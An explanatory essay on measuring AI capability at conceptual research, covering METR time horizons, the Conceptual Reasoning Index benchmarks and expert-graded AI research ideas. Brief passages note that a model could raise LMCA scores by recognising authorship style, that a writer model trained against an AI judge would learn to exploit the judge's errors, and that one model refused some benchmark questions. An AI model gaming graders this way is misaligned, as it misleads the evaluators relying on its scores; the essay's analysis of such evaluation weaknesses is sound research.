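More long tasks would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks. The attempts would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the work of designing the tasks.

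Human times are also noisy. Barry estimates that 80 percent of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. These errors tend to inflate the top of the range, because the longest recorded times are disproportionately overestimates. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, though Barry could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

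Other corrections lengthen the horizons. METR ignores people who tried a task and failed, even though a failure after six hours suggests that the task takes longer than six hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included these failures and found horizons 28 to 47 percent longer.

The doubling time is much more robust, and changed by less than 10 percent in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. If METR overestimated the length of every task by a factor of two, every model's horizon would be twice too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. It would change if the errors grew with task length. For example, if METR got short tasks right but overestimated long ones by a factor of two, recent models would appear to have gained an extra doubling. Thomas Kwa, in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), credits a METR colleague with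 pointing out that this could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025, since most of the longer tasks have no measured times.

The choice of curve also affects the estimated horizon. Barry edited the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This strictly improved its record, yet its estimated horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. The original estimate was higher because the model occasionally fails very easy tasks. A steep curve assigns almost no probability to such failures, so the fitting procedure produces a flatter curve, which reaches 50 percent at a longer task length. The set has no tasks over 30 hours that could pull down the far end of the curve. With other curves that Barry considered reasonable, estimates for this model varied by a factor of about 1.5. METR had also made a mistake in its fitting procedure, and fixing it lowered the horizons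 of recent models by up to 20 percent.

All of this makes any one model's time horizon uncertain by a factor of two or more. That is too imprecise for comparing two similar models, but it matters less for the trend, because horizons have grown several-hundredfold since GPT-4.

### Other kinds of work

A model's time horizon can vary widely between fields. METR found that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

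The method hardly works in some fields, because the time people need for a task barely predicts whether AI will succeed at it. METR's Kwa gives the example of SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. A job's price should roughly track the hours it takes, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate, and Kwa does not know why. METR found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success on questions about videos. If success does not fall as tasks get longer, the fitted curve is nearly flat and the point where it crosses 50 percent has little meaning.

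Even within software, the test tasks are tidier than most jobs because they come with complete instructions and require no knowledge of earlier decisions or cooperation with other people. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons for work inside AI companies are far shorter. Kwa adds that nobody has defined what a very long horizon would mean. A three-year project normally involves regular feedback from a manager, and none of the tasks in the original set included a conversation with a person.

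### Why conceptual research has no time horizon

Every step of the time-horizon calculation depends on a pass mark. METR needs one both to decide which people's times to average and to record whether the model succeeded. If three readers admired a set of essays and two disliked them, someone has to turn those opinions into passes and failures before fitting the formula.

For conceptual research, it is unclear what should count as successfully completing a task. Two philosophers might each spend a month on the question of what makes an AI system aligned and reach opposite conclusions. Before averaging their times, METR would have to decide that both had succeeded or choose between them. A third might work on the question for ten years and still consider it open.

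Experts could set a pass mark by convention, such as whether a paper deserves to appear in a good journal, but grading errors would distort the measured horizon. Suppose graders pass 90 percent of good papers and 40 percent of bad ones, perhaps because AI writes persuasively. A model that truly succeeds 20 percent of the time would then pass 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 50 percent of the time. In the worked example, a model with a true horizon of one hour succeeds 20 percent of the time on 157-minute tasks, so its horizon would appear to be more than two and a half hours.

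Horizons at higher success rates would be even harder to measure. If graders reject 10 percent of good papers, even a perfect researcher would pass only 90 percent of the time and so would have no 95 percent horizon. Kwa describes the same problem for software, where a few broken tasks would make it impossible to estimate a 99 percent horizon.

Even in programming, the same code can give a shorter time horizon under a stricter grading standard. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of with automatic tests. In software, people can at least find out later which standard predicts whether the code is useful.

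Models also tend to be trained on the kinds of tasks that have a pass mark. Kwa notes that anything a program can grade can serve as training material, so it is hard to build an automatically graded test that does not overstate performance on real work. The November update includes judgment tasks, such as designing evaluations and rating philosophical arguments, but the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models are weaker at the judgment tasks than at coding.

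Researchers could apply METR's method to reasoning problems with known answers, such as Redwood Research's decision theory questions, by timing people on them. This would give a time horizon for conceptual tasks with checkable answers, but it would leave out problems where experts cannot agree on what a correct answer looks like.

### Does the scale have equal units?

In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection that applies even where a pass mark exists. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale, on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each extra degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. Claims that AI is accelerating, or that one model was a bigger advance than another, require such a scale.

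A test score is related to what the test measures, which is in turn related to the ability people care about. Even if these are only loosely related, the score is good enough for ranking. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4. But the scores don't show that the first person is 50 percent better, because equal steps in the score may not match equal steps in ability.

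Time horizons are measured in hours, which are always the same length, but equal gains in hours may not be equal gains in capability. Lewis illustrates the problem by taking the hours literally. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours and 20 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. If capability grew in proportion to hours, the step between these two models would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. Counted in doublings, the step is only 1.2, compared with about 6.5 from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. The data don't show which way of counting is right.

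Lewis also points out that the horizon rises roughly exponentially with a model's total score on METR's tasks. Suppose a test has ten tasks at each doubling of length, and a model passes every task up to its horizon. Passing ten more tasks would double the horizon, whether from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty, so steady growth in the number of tasks passed would appear as exponential growth in the horizon. On this view, the steep curve of time horizons and the nearly straight line of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, show the same progress on different scales.

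Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether each doubling of the time a task takes people adds the same difficulty for AI. They used METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task is for AI, then compared this with how long it takes people. Each doubling adds a similar amount of difficulty over most of the range, but very little between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed for this unevenness, their horizon estimates for some GPT-4-era models fell outside METR's 95 percent intervals.

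This result supports Lewis for part of the range. Elsewhere it gives some reason to treat doublings as roughly equal steps, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because Nguyen and Fithian's measure of difficulty also relies on a logistic curve, which fixes in advance how a change in success rate translates into a change in difficulty. Lewis makes the same criticism of the Epoch index, where a differently shaped curve could fit the data equally well and give different intervals. The test shows only that two reasonable scales mostly agree.

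The agreement may also fail for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect the line to stay straight beyond the lengths they studied, and the best models have now reached the end of that range. Horizons could rise sharply without much change in ability if difficulty levels off again for tasks of several days, or stall while models keep improving if difficulty rises more steeply.

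Lewis's objection is a serious problem for claims about how fast AI is improving, but less of one for the definition of the gap. Measuring the gap in calendar time requires only a test of expert level for each kind of research, and the two tests need not share a scale. Forecasting the gap is harder, because using the time-horizon trend to predict when AI will do empirical research at expert level means assuming that future doublings will come as easily as past ones, and there is no such trend for conceptual research.

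## Tests of conceptual reasoning

Researchers can track progress on parts of conceptual research with ordinary benchmark scores, although nobody can compute a time horizon for it. In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues, from Redwood Research and Anthropic, published the Conceptual Reasoning Index, a weighted average of three benchmarks. In LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), models rate arguments and score well if their ratings match those of experts. ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) tests whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are logically consistent. DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) contains multiple-choice questions about decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose.

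| Benchmark | What the model does | Items that count | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates arguments against a position | 1,461 arguments | 60% | About 85 |
| ACCoRD | Gives probabilities or ranks options | 567 constraints | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answers decision theory questions | 407 questions | 20% | About 100 |

Random guessing scores 0 on the index, and a perfect performer would score about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). The best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1.

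### Why LMCA uses arguments

A benchmark of philosophical conclusions would need an answer key, but nobody knows whether people have free will or whether GPT-5 is conscious. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) therefore grade arguments instead of conclusions. They hold that people can judge an argument more easily than they can settle the question it addresses, especially when the argument replies to a particular text.

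Their example is utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall. Suppose Alice defends it. Bob could reply that it clashes with moral intuitions, since many people think it wrong to push someone in front of a runaway trolley even to save five others. He could also object that it breaks down when the amounts of welfare are infinite. A reader who is undecided about utilitarianism can still see that both objections are sensible if Alice has not addressed them. The reader can also see that the first is more central, and that the second hardly matters if Alice was discussing only finite cases.

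Cooper and colleagues cite philosophy as evidence. Philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet opponents often agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. The approach also assumes that judging arguments well leads to better conclusions. The support for this assumption is weaker. People usually reach philosophical views by weighing arguments, but a whole field can rely on a method that works badly.

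### The rubric, and an argument that Claude misjudged

Each LMCA entry consists of a position text and one or more critiques of it. Experts rate every critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales. The two most important are centrality and strength. Centrality is how much it would weaken the position if the claims under attack were false. Strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Their product estimates how much of the position the critique refutes.

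Suppose a position holds that X and Y each have an independent 50 percent chance of being true and that either would make Z true, so Z has a 75 percent chance. Without X, the chance of Z falls by a third, from 75 to 50 percent, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of one third. If the critique makes X half as likely, its strength is 0.5, and the product of centrality and strength is one sixth.

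Four other scales cover correctness (the share of the critique that is true), clarity, dead weight (padding that makes no argument), and whether the critique sticks to a single issue. The last scale is the overall rating. Experts start with the product of centrality and strength, then adjust for insight, errors and other factors. An appeal to authority, such as "Most philosophers reject this", has a strength of 0 even if it is true.

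One entry concerns the gap between "is" and "ought", the idea that purely factual premises never imply a moral conclusion. The position text claims to bridge the gap with this argument:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows, and both premises look factual, since one describes a belief and the other describes how accurate someone's beliefs are.

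Premise 1 only reports what Aunt Dahlia thinks, and someone who rejected all morality could accept it, so the critique that it already contains an "ought" is mistaken. A better critique is that premise 2 implies a moral claim, because if all her beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do.

Three experts gave the first critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, and the second 0.95, 1 and 1. They gave the first critique full marks for centrality, since the argument would fail if premise 1 were a moral claim, but rated its strength at most 0.1.

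Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9 overall, one of its largest errors in the dataset. It noted that premise 1 is grammatically a description, which defeats the critique, but then concluded that the content of the belief brings in a moral claim anyway, and praised the critique for spotting it. Cooper and colleagues consider this a typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong answer with little reasoning. When they showed models worked examples first, the models reasoned more carefully and avoided some of these errors.

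### From ranking to correlation

In 2025 the main LMCA measure was whether a model put critiques of the same position in the same order as Emery Cooper, who rated almost all of them. For each pair of critiques, the model's loss is zero if it orders them as Cooper did, the difference between Cooper's two ratings if it reverses them, and half that difference if it ties them. Cooper and colleagues average these losses over the pairs for each position, then over positions.

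Cooper rated the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument 0 and the good one 1, so a model that preferred the bad one would receive the maximum penalty of 1. A model that rated the bad critique 0.9 and the good one 0.95 would receive no penalty. The table adds an invented third critique of middling quality. The model's 0.9 rating is real, but its other ratings are invented.

| Critique | Expert's rating | Model's rating |
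|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 contains an "ought" | 0 | 0.9 |
| Invented, of middling quality | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Premise 2 is a moral claim | 1 | 0.95 |

The model gets one pair wrong by rating the bad critique above the middling one. It loses 0.4 on that pair and nothing on the other two, for an average loss of 0.13. Random ratings would lose half of each difference on average, or (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5)/3 = 0.33.

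On the real data, random ratings had a loss of 0.173. The best model, GPT-5, had a loss of 0.080, just under half of that, and Claude Opus 4 had a loss of 0.099. With margins of error around 0.017, these results could separate strong models from weak ones but not GPT-5 from the models closest to it. This was partly because there were too few usable comparisons. Only 279 of the 442 positions had two or more critiques, and few had a good spread of strong and weak ones.

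LMCA now uses a different measure. Epoch AI describes the score as the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. If the model rates critique *i* as *m*ᵢ, the experts' average is *h*ᵢ, and *M* and *H* are the means of these ratings over the whole dataset, the correlation is

*r* = Σ(*m*ᵢ − *M*)(*h*ᵢ − *H*) / √(Σ(*m*ᵢ − *M*)² × Σ(*h*ᵢ − *H*)²).

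The correlation equals 1 if the two sets of ratings rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. In the three-critique example it is 0.21, which gives a score of 21. The model scored fairly well on the ranking measure, but correlation is affected more by how highly the model rated a worthless critique.

Correlation does not depend on how high a model's ratings are overall or how much of the scale they cover, but measures of absolute error do. In 2025 only a few of the best models had a smaller squared error than a judge who gave every critique the average rating, a little over 0.3. Correlation can also use positions with only one critique. However, it compares critiques of unrelated positions, so a model can score better by learning which kinds of text tend to get high ratings.

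### Consistency and decision theory

ACCoRD checks whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, so it does not need an answer key or expert ratings. For example, one copy of a model might estimate the probability that some current AI system is conscious, while another estimates the probability that such a system is conscious and can suffer. Nobody knows whether any AI is conscious, but if the answers are 10 and 15 percent, at least one is wrong, because the second claim includes the first.

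Models generated nearly 14,000 constraints like this, of 18 types. Automated checks filtered them, and Cooper and colleagues then checked and approved 567. Only these count towards the index. All of them require answers in the form of probabilities or an order of preference.

The test is much better at revealing bad reasoning than at confirming good reasoning. A model could satisfy the constraint by answering 50 percent to both questions about consciousness without reasoning about either, or by having absurd beliefs that are consistent with each other. Cooper and colleagues treat inconsistency mainly as a warning that people should not trust a model's reasoning on those questions by default, and the test supports that use.

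DTBench is closer to an ordinary exam. Its questions resemble Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take either a closed box or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if a very accurate predictor predicted that the player would take only that box, and is otherwise empty. Under evidential decision theory, the player should take only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. Under causal decision theory, the player should take both, because the choice can't change what the boxes already contain.

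Epoch AI explains that DTBench does not score 130 questions about models' attitudes, such as which choice they recommend, because philosophers disagree about which decision theory is right. One of the 407 scored questions might be what evidential decision theory recommends in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is right 99 percent of the time. The answer is to take only the closed box, which has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, compared with 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 for taking both boxes. Caspar Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote the vast majority of the questions, and Emery Cooper independently checked every answer.

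DTBench tests whether a model can work out what a theory implies in a confusing situation. It doesn't test whether the model can tell which theory to believe, which is what most of the philosophical dispute is about.

Claude Fable 5 scored 98 percent on DTBench. Random guessing gets 40 percent, so this is about 97 on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 100. Models are still well below the ceiling on LMCA. We would expect this difference if performance depends more on whether answers can be checked than on whether a task involves argument, because DTBench is the one with an answer key. But the comparison is weak evidence, since the DTBench questions may be easier.

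### What the scores show so far

Cooper and colleagues found that index scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of flattening. They loosely expect LMCA to start saturating around August 2027. Further gains in the index will probably have to come mostly from its other two parts, because DTBench leaves almost no room for improvement. If Claude Opus 5 did as well on DTBench as Claude Fable 5, its weighted average on those two parts was about 68, compared with about 89 for a perfect performer.

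Gregory Lewis's objection to treating equal gains in a capability score as equal gains in capability applies here too. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the line must eventually flatten, even if models keep improving at the same rate.

The 2025 results include a more direct clue about why conceptual reasoning might lag. Models trained to reason at length before answering had made rapid progress in mathematics and coding. Cooper and colleagues tested the same models with and without this extended reasoning and found little change in how well they ranked critiques. Claude Opus 4.1's loss fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112, both within the margins of error. The researchers' best guess was that developers had trained extended reasoning mostly on problems with checkable answers, and that the skill did not carry over to ranking critiques. The models are more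 than a year old, so newer training may have changed the result.

The index might also just measure general ability. In 2025, LMCA ranked models in much the same order as general leaderboards did, with newer and larger models usually ahead. This is somewhat reassuring, because a test on which the best models did badly would be suspect, but a test that always gave the same ranking as other tests would add no information.

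By August 2026, Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many other benchmarks, but each scored lower on the index than another model from the same company. Claude Opus 5 answered the questions that Claude Fable 5 refused, which probably brought those two models' scores closer together. The index therefore seems to measure something slightly different from general ability, although refusals and chance could explain part of the difference in rankings.

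### How closely the experts agree

An LMCA score depends on the quality of the ratings behind it. Cooper and colleagues checked these ratings in 2025, when the dataset had 951 critiques, using a second measure that covers all the scales. It measures disagreement between ratings, with 0 meaning complete agreement. If the critique is reasonably clear, the difference in overall ratings has a weight of 0.5, the product of centrality and strength has 0.2, clarity and correctness have 0.1 each, and dead weight and single issue have 0.05 each.

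Claude Opus 4's rating of the bad Aunt Dahlia critique differs from Emery Cooper's by 0.73 on this measure. Of this, 0.45 comes from an error of 0.9 in the overall rating, 0.18 from an error of 0.9 in the product, and 0.1 from an error of 1 in correctness.

The other experts were much closer to Cooper. The table shows the average difference from her first ratings, for each expert and for GPT-5 on the same critiques:

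| Second expert | Critiques rated by both | Expert's difference | GPT-5's difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

In each case, the expert agreed with Cooper more closely than the best model did. The difference is clear for Oesterheld and Nguyen, but the margins of error overlap for Kastner.

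A more thorough test used 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four experts rated all of them without seeing each other's ratings, and two more rated some. They then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements, with instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed. The experts' ratings differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and by 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's ratings differed from it by 0.169.

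These figures are somewhat biased in the experts' favour, because each expert's own rating is part of the average and pulls the average towards it. GPT-5 had no such advantage. The figures from before the discussion are a better guide to reliability, because the experts' ratings were no longer independent after seven hours of meetings.

The discussion showed that most of the large disagreements arose because experts had read a text differently or had different standards for how much detail a critique needs. The experts resolved the vast majority of these disagreements to within 0.3. In one case, experts who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was true still largely agreed on how strong the critique was. That supports the central idea of LMCA, though it is a single case.

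Three large disagreements remained. One concerned a critique of the position that poverty does not make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth. Both live under the same constraint, so it seems odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Experts' overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling they found the comparison. Many philosophical disputes depend on such intuitions, so some of this disagreement will probably remain however much the rubric improves.

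### How noise sets the ceiling

The estimated ceiling of 85 comes from the disagreement between experts. The standard formula treats each expert rating *h* as the sum of a true rating *t* and a random error *e* that has nothing to do with *t*. Reliability *R* is then the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between critiques:

*R* = var(*t*) / var(*h*).

A perfect judge would report *t* every time. The covariance of *t* and *h* is var(*t*), because the error is unrelated to *t*. The perfect judge's correlation with the expert ratings is therefore

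var(*t*) / (sd(*t*) × sd(*h*)) = sd(*t*) / sd(*h*) = √*R*.

A ceiling of 0.85 implies a reliability of 0.85², or about 0.72, so roughly 28 percent of the variance in the ratings is noise. Dividing a model's score by the ceiling estimates how well its ratings would correlate with noise-free ratings. A score of 70 corresponds to a correlation of 70/85, or about 0.82.

The formula also gives a rough human baseline. Two equally noisy experts would correlate with each other at *R*, because both make errors, so a second expert who took LMCA as a test would score about 72, well below the ideal judge's 85. A model that scored 78 would agree with the expert ratings better than a second expert would, but it would still be a worse judge than the ideal.

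Having more experts rate each critique would raise the ceiling. If a single expert's ratings have reliability *R*, the average of *k* independent experts' ratings has reliability *kR*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*R*). With *R* = 0.72, averaging two experts gives a reliability of 0.84 and a ceiling of about 92, and averaging four gives a reliability of 0.91 and a ceiling of about 96.

The dataset has 2,140 ratings for 1,461 critiques, so at least 782 critiques have only one rating. Cooper alone supplied 1,445 of the ratings. Experts need about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique. If those 782 critiques were all short, a second rating for each would take between 65 and 195 hours, far less time than the human attempts METR would need for a set of 32-hour tasks.

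The formula assumes that errors are random. If the experts share a mistaken view, the calculation counts it as part of the true rating, and a model has to share the mistake to reach the ceiling. The ceiling of 85 is the limit for a judge who always gives the true rating, so a model could exceed it by learning to predict the habits of the main rater, Emery Cooper.

### METR's results

METR (2026) ran LMCA in its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, as one of a small number of evaluations that supplemented information from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks. Later that month, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 over ten working days on five tasks, one of which was LMCA.

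The philosophical arguments in METR's November update probably came from LMCA too. Newsroom America reports that models rated them less well than humans did, which fits the August finding by Cooper and colleagues that experts agreed with each other more closely than models agreed with experts. The size of the gap depends on the standard used. A model that scored 68 would be only 4 points below a typical second expert, by the calculation above, but 17 below a perfect judge.

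Claims about new models often leave out conceptual reasoning. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, largely because Mythos did well at speeding up the training of a small language model. A model can improve that much on verifiable tasks without getting better at judging arguments.

### What else could raise an LMCA score

Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could do well on LMCA in meaningless ways, such as by recognising who wrote a critique. They warn that critiques written by models are disproportionately weak, while the long ones they wrote themselves are almost always strong and have a distinctive style.

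The effect could be large, because models wrote 478 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version. Suppose that critiques by models have an average rating of 0.15, those by people average 0.5, and the standard deviation of all ratings is 0.35. These figures are invented, but they fit the real average of a little over 0.3. A judge that correctly identified whether a model or a person wrote each critique, and rated it on that alone, would then have a correlation of (0.35 × 0.5)/0.35 = 0.5, for a score of 50.

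Cooper and colleagues reduced this problem by adding model-written critiques that the best AI judges had rated highly, some correctly and some wrongly, as well as critiques on which those judges disagreed. Style alone is less useful for judging these. Because this selection favoured critiques that those judges found difficult, it may also have lowered their scores, which would make later models seem to have improved slightly more than they had. The human raters did not see where a critique came from, but they could often tell that a model had written it, so style may have influenced them too.

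AI judges also affected the ratings because Cooper rechecked those on which she disagreed most with the strongest AI judges. Correcting mistakes only where a model disagrees tends to move the ratings towards the model's. In the 52-critique test she rechecked nearly all her ratings, and her impression was that rechecking helped much more than seeing the AI judgments did.

Reliance on one main rater is harder to fix. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques, and Oesterheld rated those 16. The same two people wrote or checked the DTBench questions, so 80 percent of the index depends heavily on their judgment. Other experts' ratings agreed closely with Cooper's, but the group is small and its members work on similar questions. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results.

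Whether a broader group would give truer ratings depends on whether philosophical questions have objectively correct answers. Carlsmith, in an essay on what he calls human-like philosophy, thinks that some may not. One of his examples is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People have to extend their existing moral ideas to the case, and he doubts that there is a single right way to do so. Teaching an AI to do this well might be more like bringing it up in a particular culture than teaching it mathematics.

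If Carlsmith is right, human ratings are the proper standard for such questions, and the main difficulty is choosing the humans. He does not extend this to all conceptual research; he thinks, for instance, that AI could do much of the work on safety cases without matching human ways of thinking very closely. LMCA combines ethics and politics with AI safety and decision theory, so separate scores for each topic would be more useful than a single number.

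### Judging arguments and producing them

LMCA gives the model a position and a critique, so the scores in the index measure only how well it judges critiques. A researcher has to find the objection, and often the question too, so a model that judges critiques well is not necessarily a good researcher.

Cooper and colleagues also have a method for testing how well a model writes critiques. The model writes a new critique of a position that already has three expert-rated critiques. A second model then rates the new one after seeing the rubric and the three rated examples. They say these ratings are fairly accurate, and they hope to add the test to the index later.

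The method makes new critiques easy to grade, and the three examples give the judge a standard for that position. Its weakness is that the judge must recognise arguments at least as good as those the writer can produce. If Claude Opus 4 had been the judge, a writer could have earned 0.9 with the mistaken objection to Aunt Dahlia's first premise. The risk is greater when both models come from the same company, because they are likely to make the same mistakes. It would be greater still if a developer trained the writer to get high ratings from the judge, since training would reward critiques that exploit the judge's errors. Regular expert checks of the highest-rated critiques would catch some of these errors.

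Even a reliable version of such a test would cover only short criticism. Conceptual research also involves proposing definitions and building theories that withstand many objections at once. Experts have to grade this work as a whole, which is slower and has its own problems.

### Other tests of argument

Older datasets, which Cooper and colleagues reviewed in 2025, contain ratings of arguments, but most measure something easier or different. DebateBench is the closest to LMCA. It has transcripts of competitive debates and the judges' ratings of each speech. The judges are experienced, but they assess performance in a contest. VivesDebate is similar, although its debates are all about surrogacy and were originally in Catalan. IBM built several large collections for its Project Debater, but the arguments are only a sentence or two long and paid members of the public rated them.

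Some tests have definite answers. On the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, test-takers identify which assumption an argument relies on or which fact would refute it. Such questions resemble a yes-or-no version of LMCA's centrality scale. In another dataset, models have to identify standard fallacies, such as circular reasoning. Like DTBench, these tests cover parts of reasoning that a program can grade.

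Several experiments have tested whether arguments written by AI persuade non-experts. High persuasiveness is poor evidence of good conceptual reasoning, since misleading arguments can persuade too. It is also a reason to be cautious about any test in which people judge text written by AI.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) trained models to avoid risky gambles, on the theory that cautious AI systems would be easier to make deals with. It used LMCA and DTBench to check whether the training had also changed the models' reasoning. This use is less demanding than forecasting when AI will do conceptual research at expert level. To compare a model before and after training, the score only has to fall if the model's reasoning gets worse, while a forecast needs the score to predict the quality of actual research.

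To test that, researchers could have several models write conceptual papers, ask experts to grade them without knowing which model wrote each one, and compare the grades with the models' LMCA scores. Noise would lower the observed correlation. If the true correlation were 0.8 and the experts' grades had a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation would be 0.8 × √0.5, or about 0.57, even with no error in the LMCA scores.

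Newer models tend to do better at almost everything, so comparing models released over several years would show a strong correlation between research quality and nearly any benchmark. Comparing models of similar general ability but different LMCA scores, such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, would be a harder and more informative test of whether LMCA scores predict research quality.

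## Experts judging ideas, evaluation designs and papers

LMCA tests only how well a model judges arguments. To measure how well AI comes up with ideas, plans research and writes papers, experts have to grade its output.

### Ideas rated before anyone tried them

Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University compared AI and human research ideas in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, and paid each $300 to write a project proposal. The five best proposals earned another $1,000 each. Every proposal had to be about prompting, or improving a language model's results by changing its instructions, and address one of seven topics, such as factual accuracy or safety.

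An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. It generated about 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed the duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. Si and colleagues entered 49 of the agent's top-ranked proposals in the study, along with 49 that Si chose by hand from its output. The two sets overlapped. All the proposals followed one template, and a language model rewrote them in a uniform style to hide who had written them. Then 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews, scoring each proposal from 1 to 10:

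| Average score | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by AI | AI ideas, chosen by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI's ideas differed most clearly from the human ones in novelty, where they scored 0.8 points higher, a little under half a standard deviation. The difference held whether Si and colleagues treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. On the overall score, the ideas the agent ranked highest scored almost the same as the human ones.

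The human ideas were probably not the best these researchers had. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43 percent of their own past ideas. Researchers also had good reason to keep their most promising ideas for themselves. The scores don't show how often the agent repeated itself. Only about 200 of each 4,000 ideas it generated were distinct, so running it for longer mostly produced repeats.

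Reviewers also disagreed a lot about individual proposals. Si and colleagues split the reviewers in half and checked whether the second half agreed with the first about which ideas were in the top and bottom quarters. The two halves agreed 56 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The same calculation gives 66 percent for 2021 submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The best AI judge agreed with the human reviewers 53 percent of the time. With this much disagreement, 298 reviews are enough to show that one group of ideas has a higher average score than another, but hardly enough to identify the good ideas within a group.

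### The same ideas after the experiments

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang tested whether the ratings predicted how experts would judge the ideas once they had been carried out. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one proposal, 24 from the AI and 19 from people. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours running the experiments and writing a four-page paper. They could adjust the details of an experiment but had to keep the central idea. Other experts then reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

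The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures that the two studies shared: novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall. The AI ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many of the measures. With only 43 projects, the evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell more is stronger than the evidence that the human ideas ended up better.

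A fall in the effectiveness score is easy to explain. The first reviewers could judge a proposal's expected results only by how plausible they sounded. The second group could see whether the method worked and what the experiments had left out.

The fall in novelty is harder to explain, because an experiment cannot change whether somebody had the idea before. The first reviewers may have given credit for unfamiliar wording. Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi (2025) found evidence for this in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*. They asked 13 experts to read 50 research documents written by AI and search for earlier work that matched. The experts judged that 24 percent of the documents paraphrased or borrowed heavily from existing methods. Ordinary reviewers usually don't search this way, because they assume that an author has not disguised someone else's idea.

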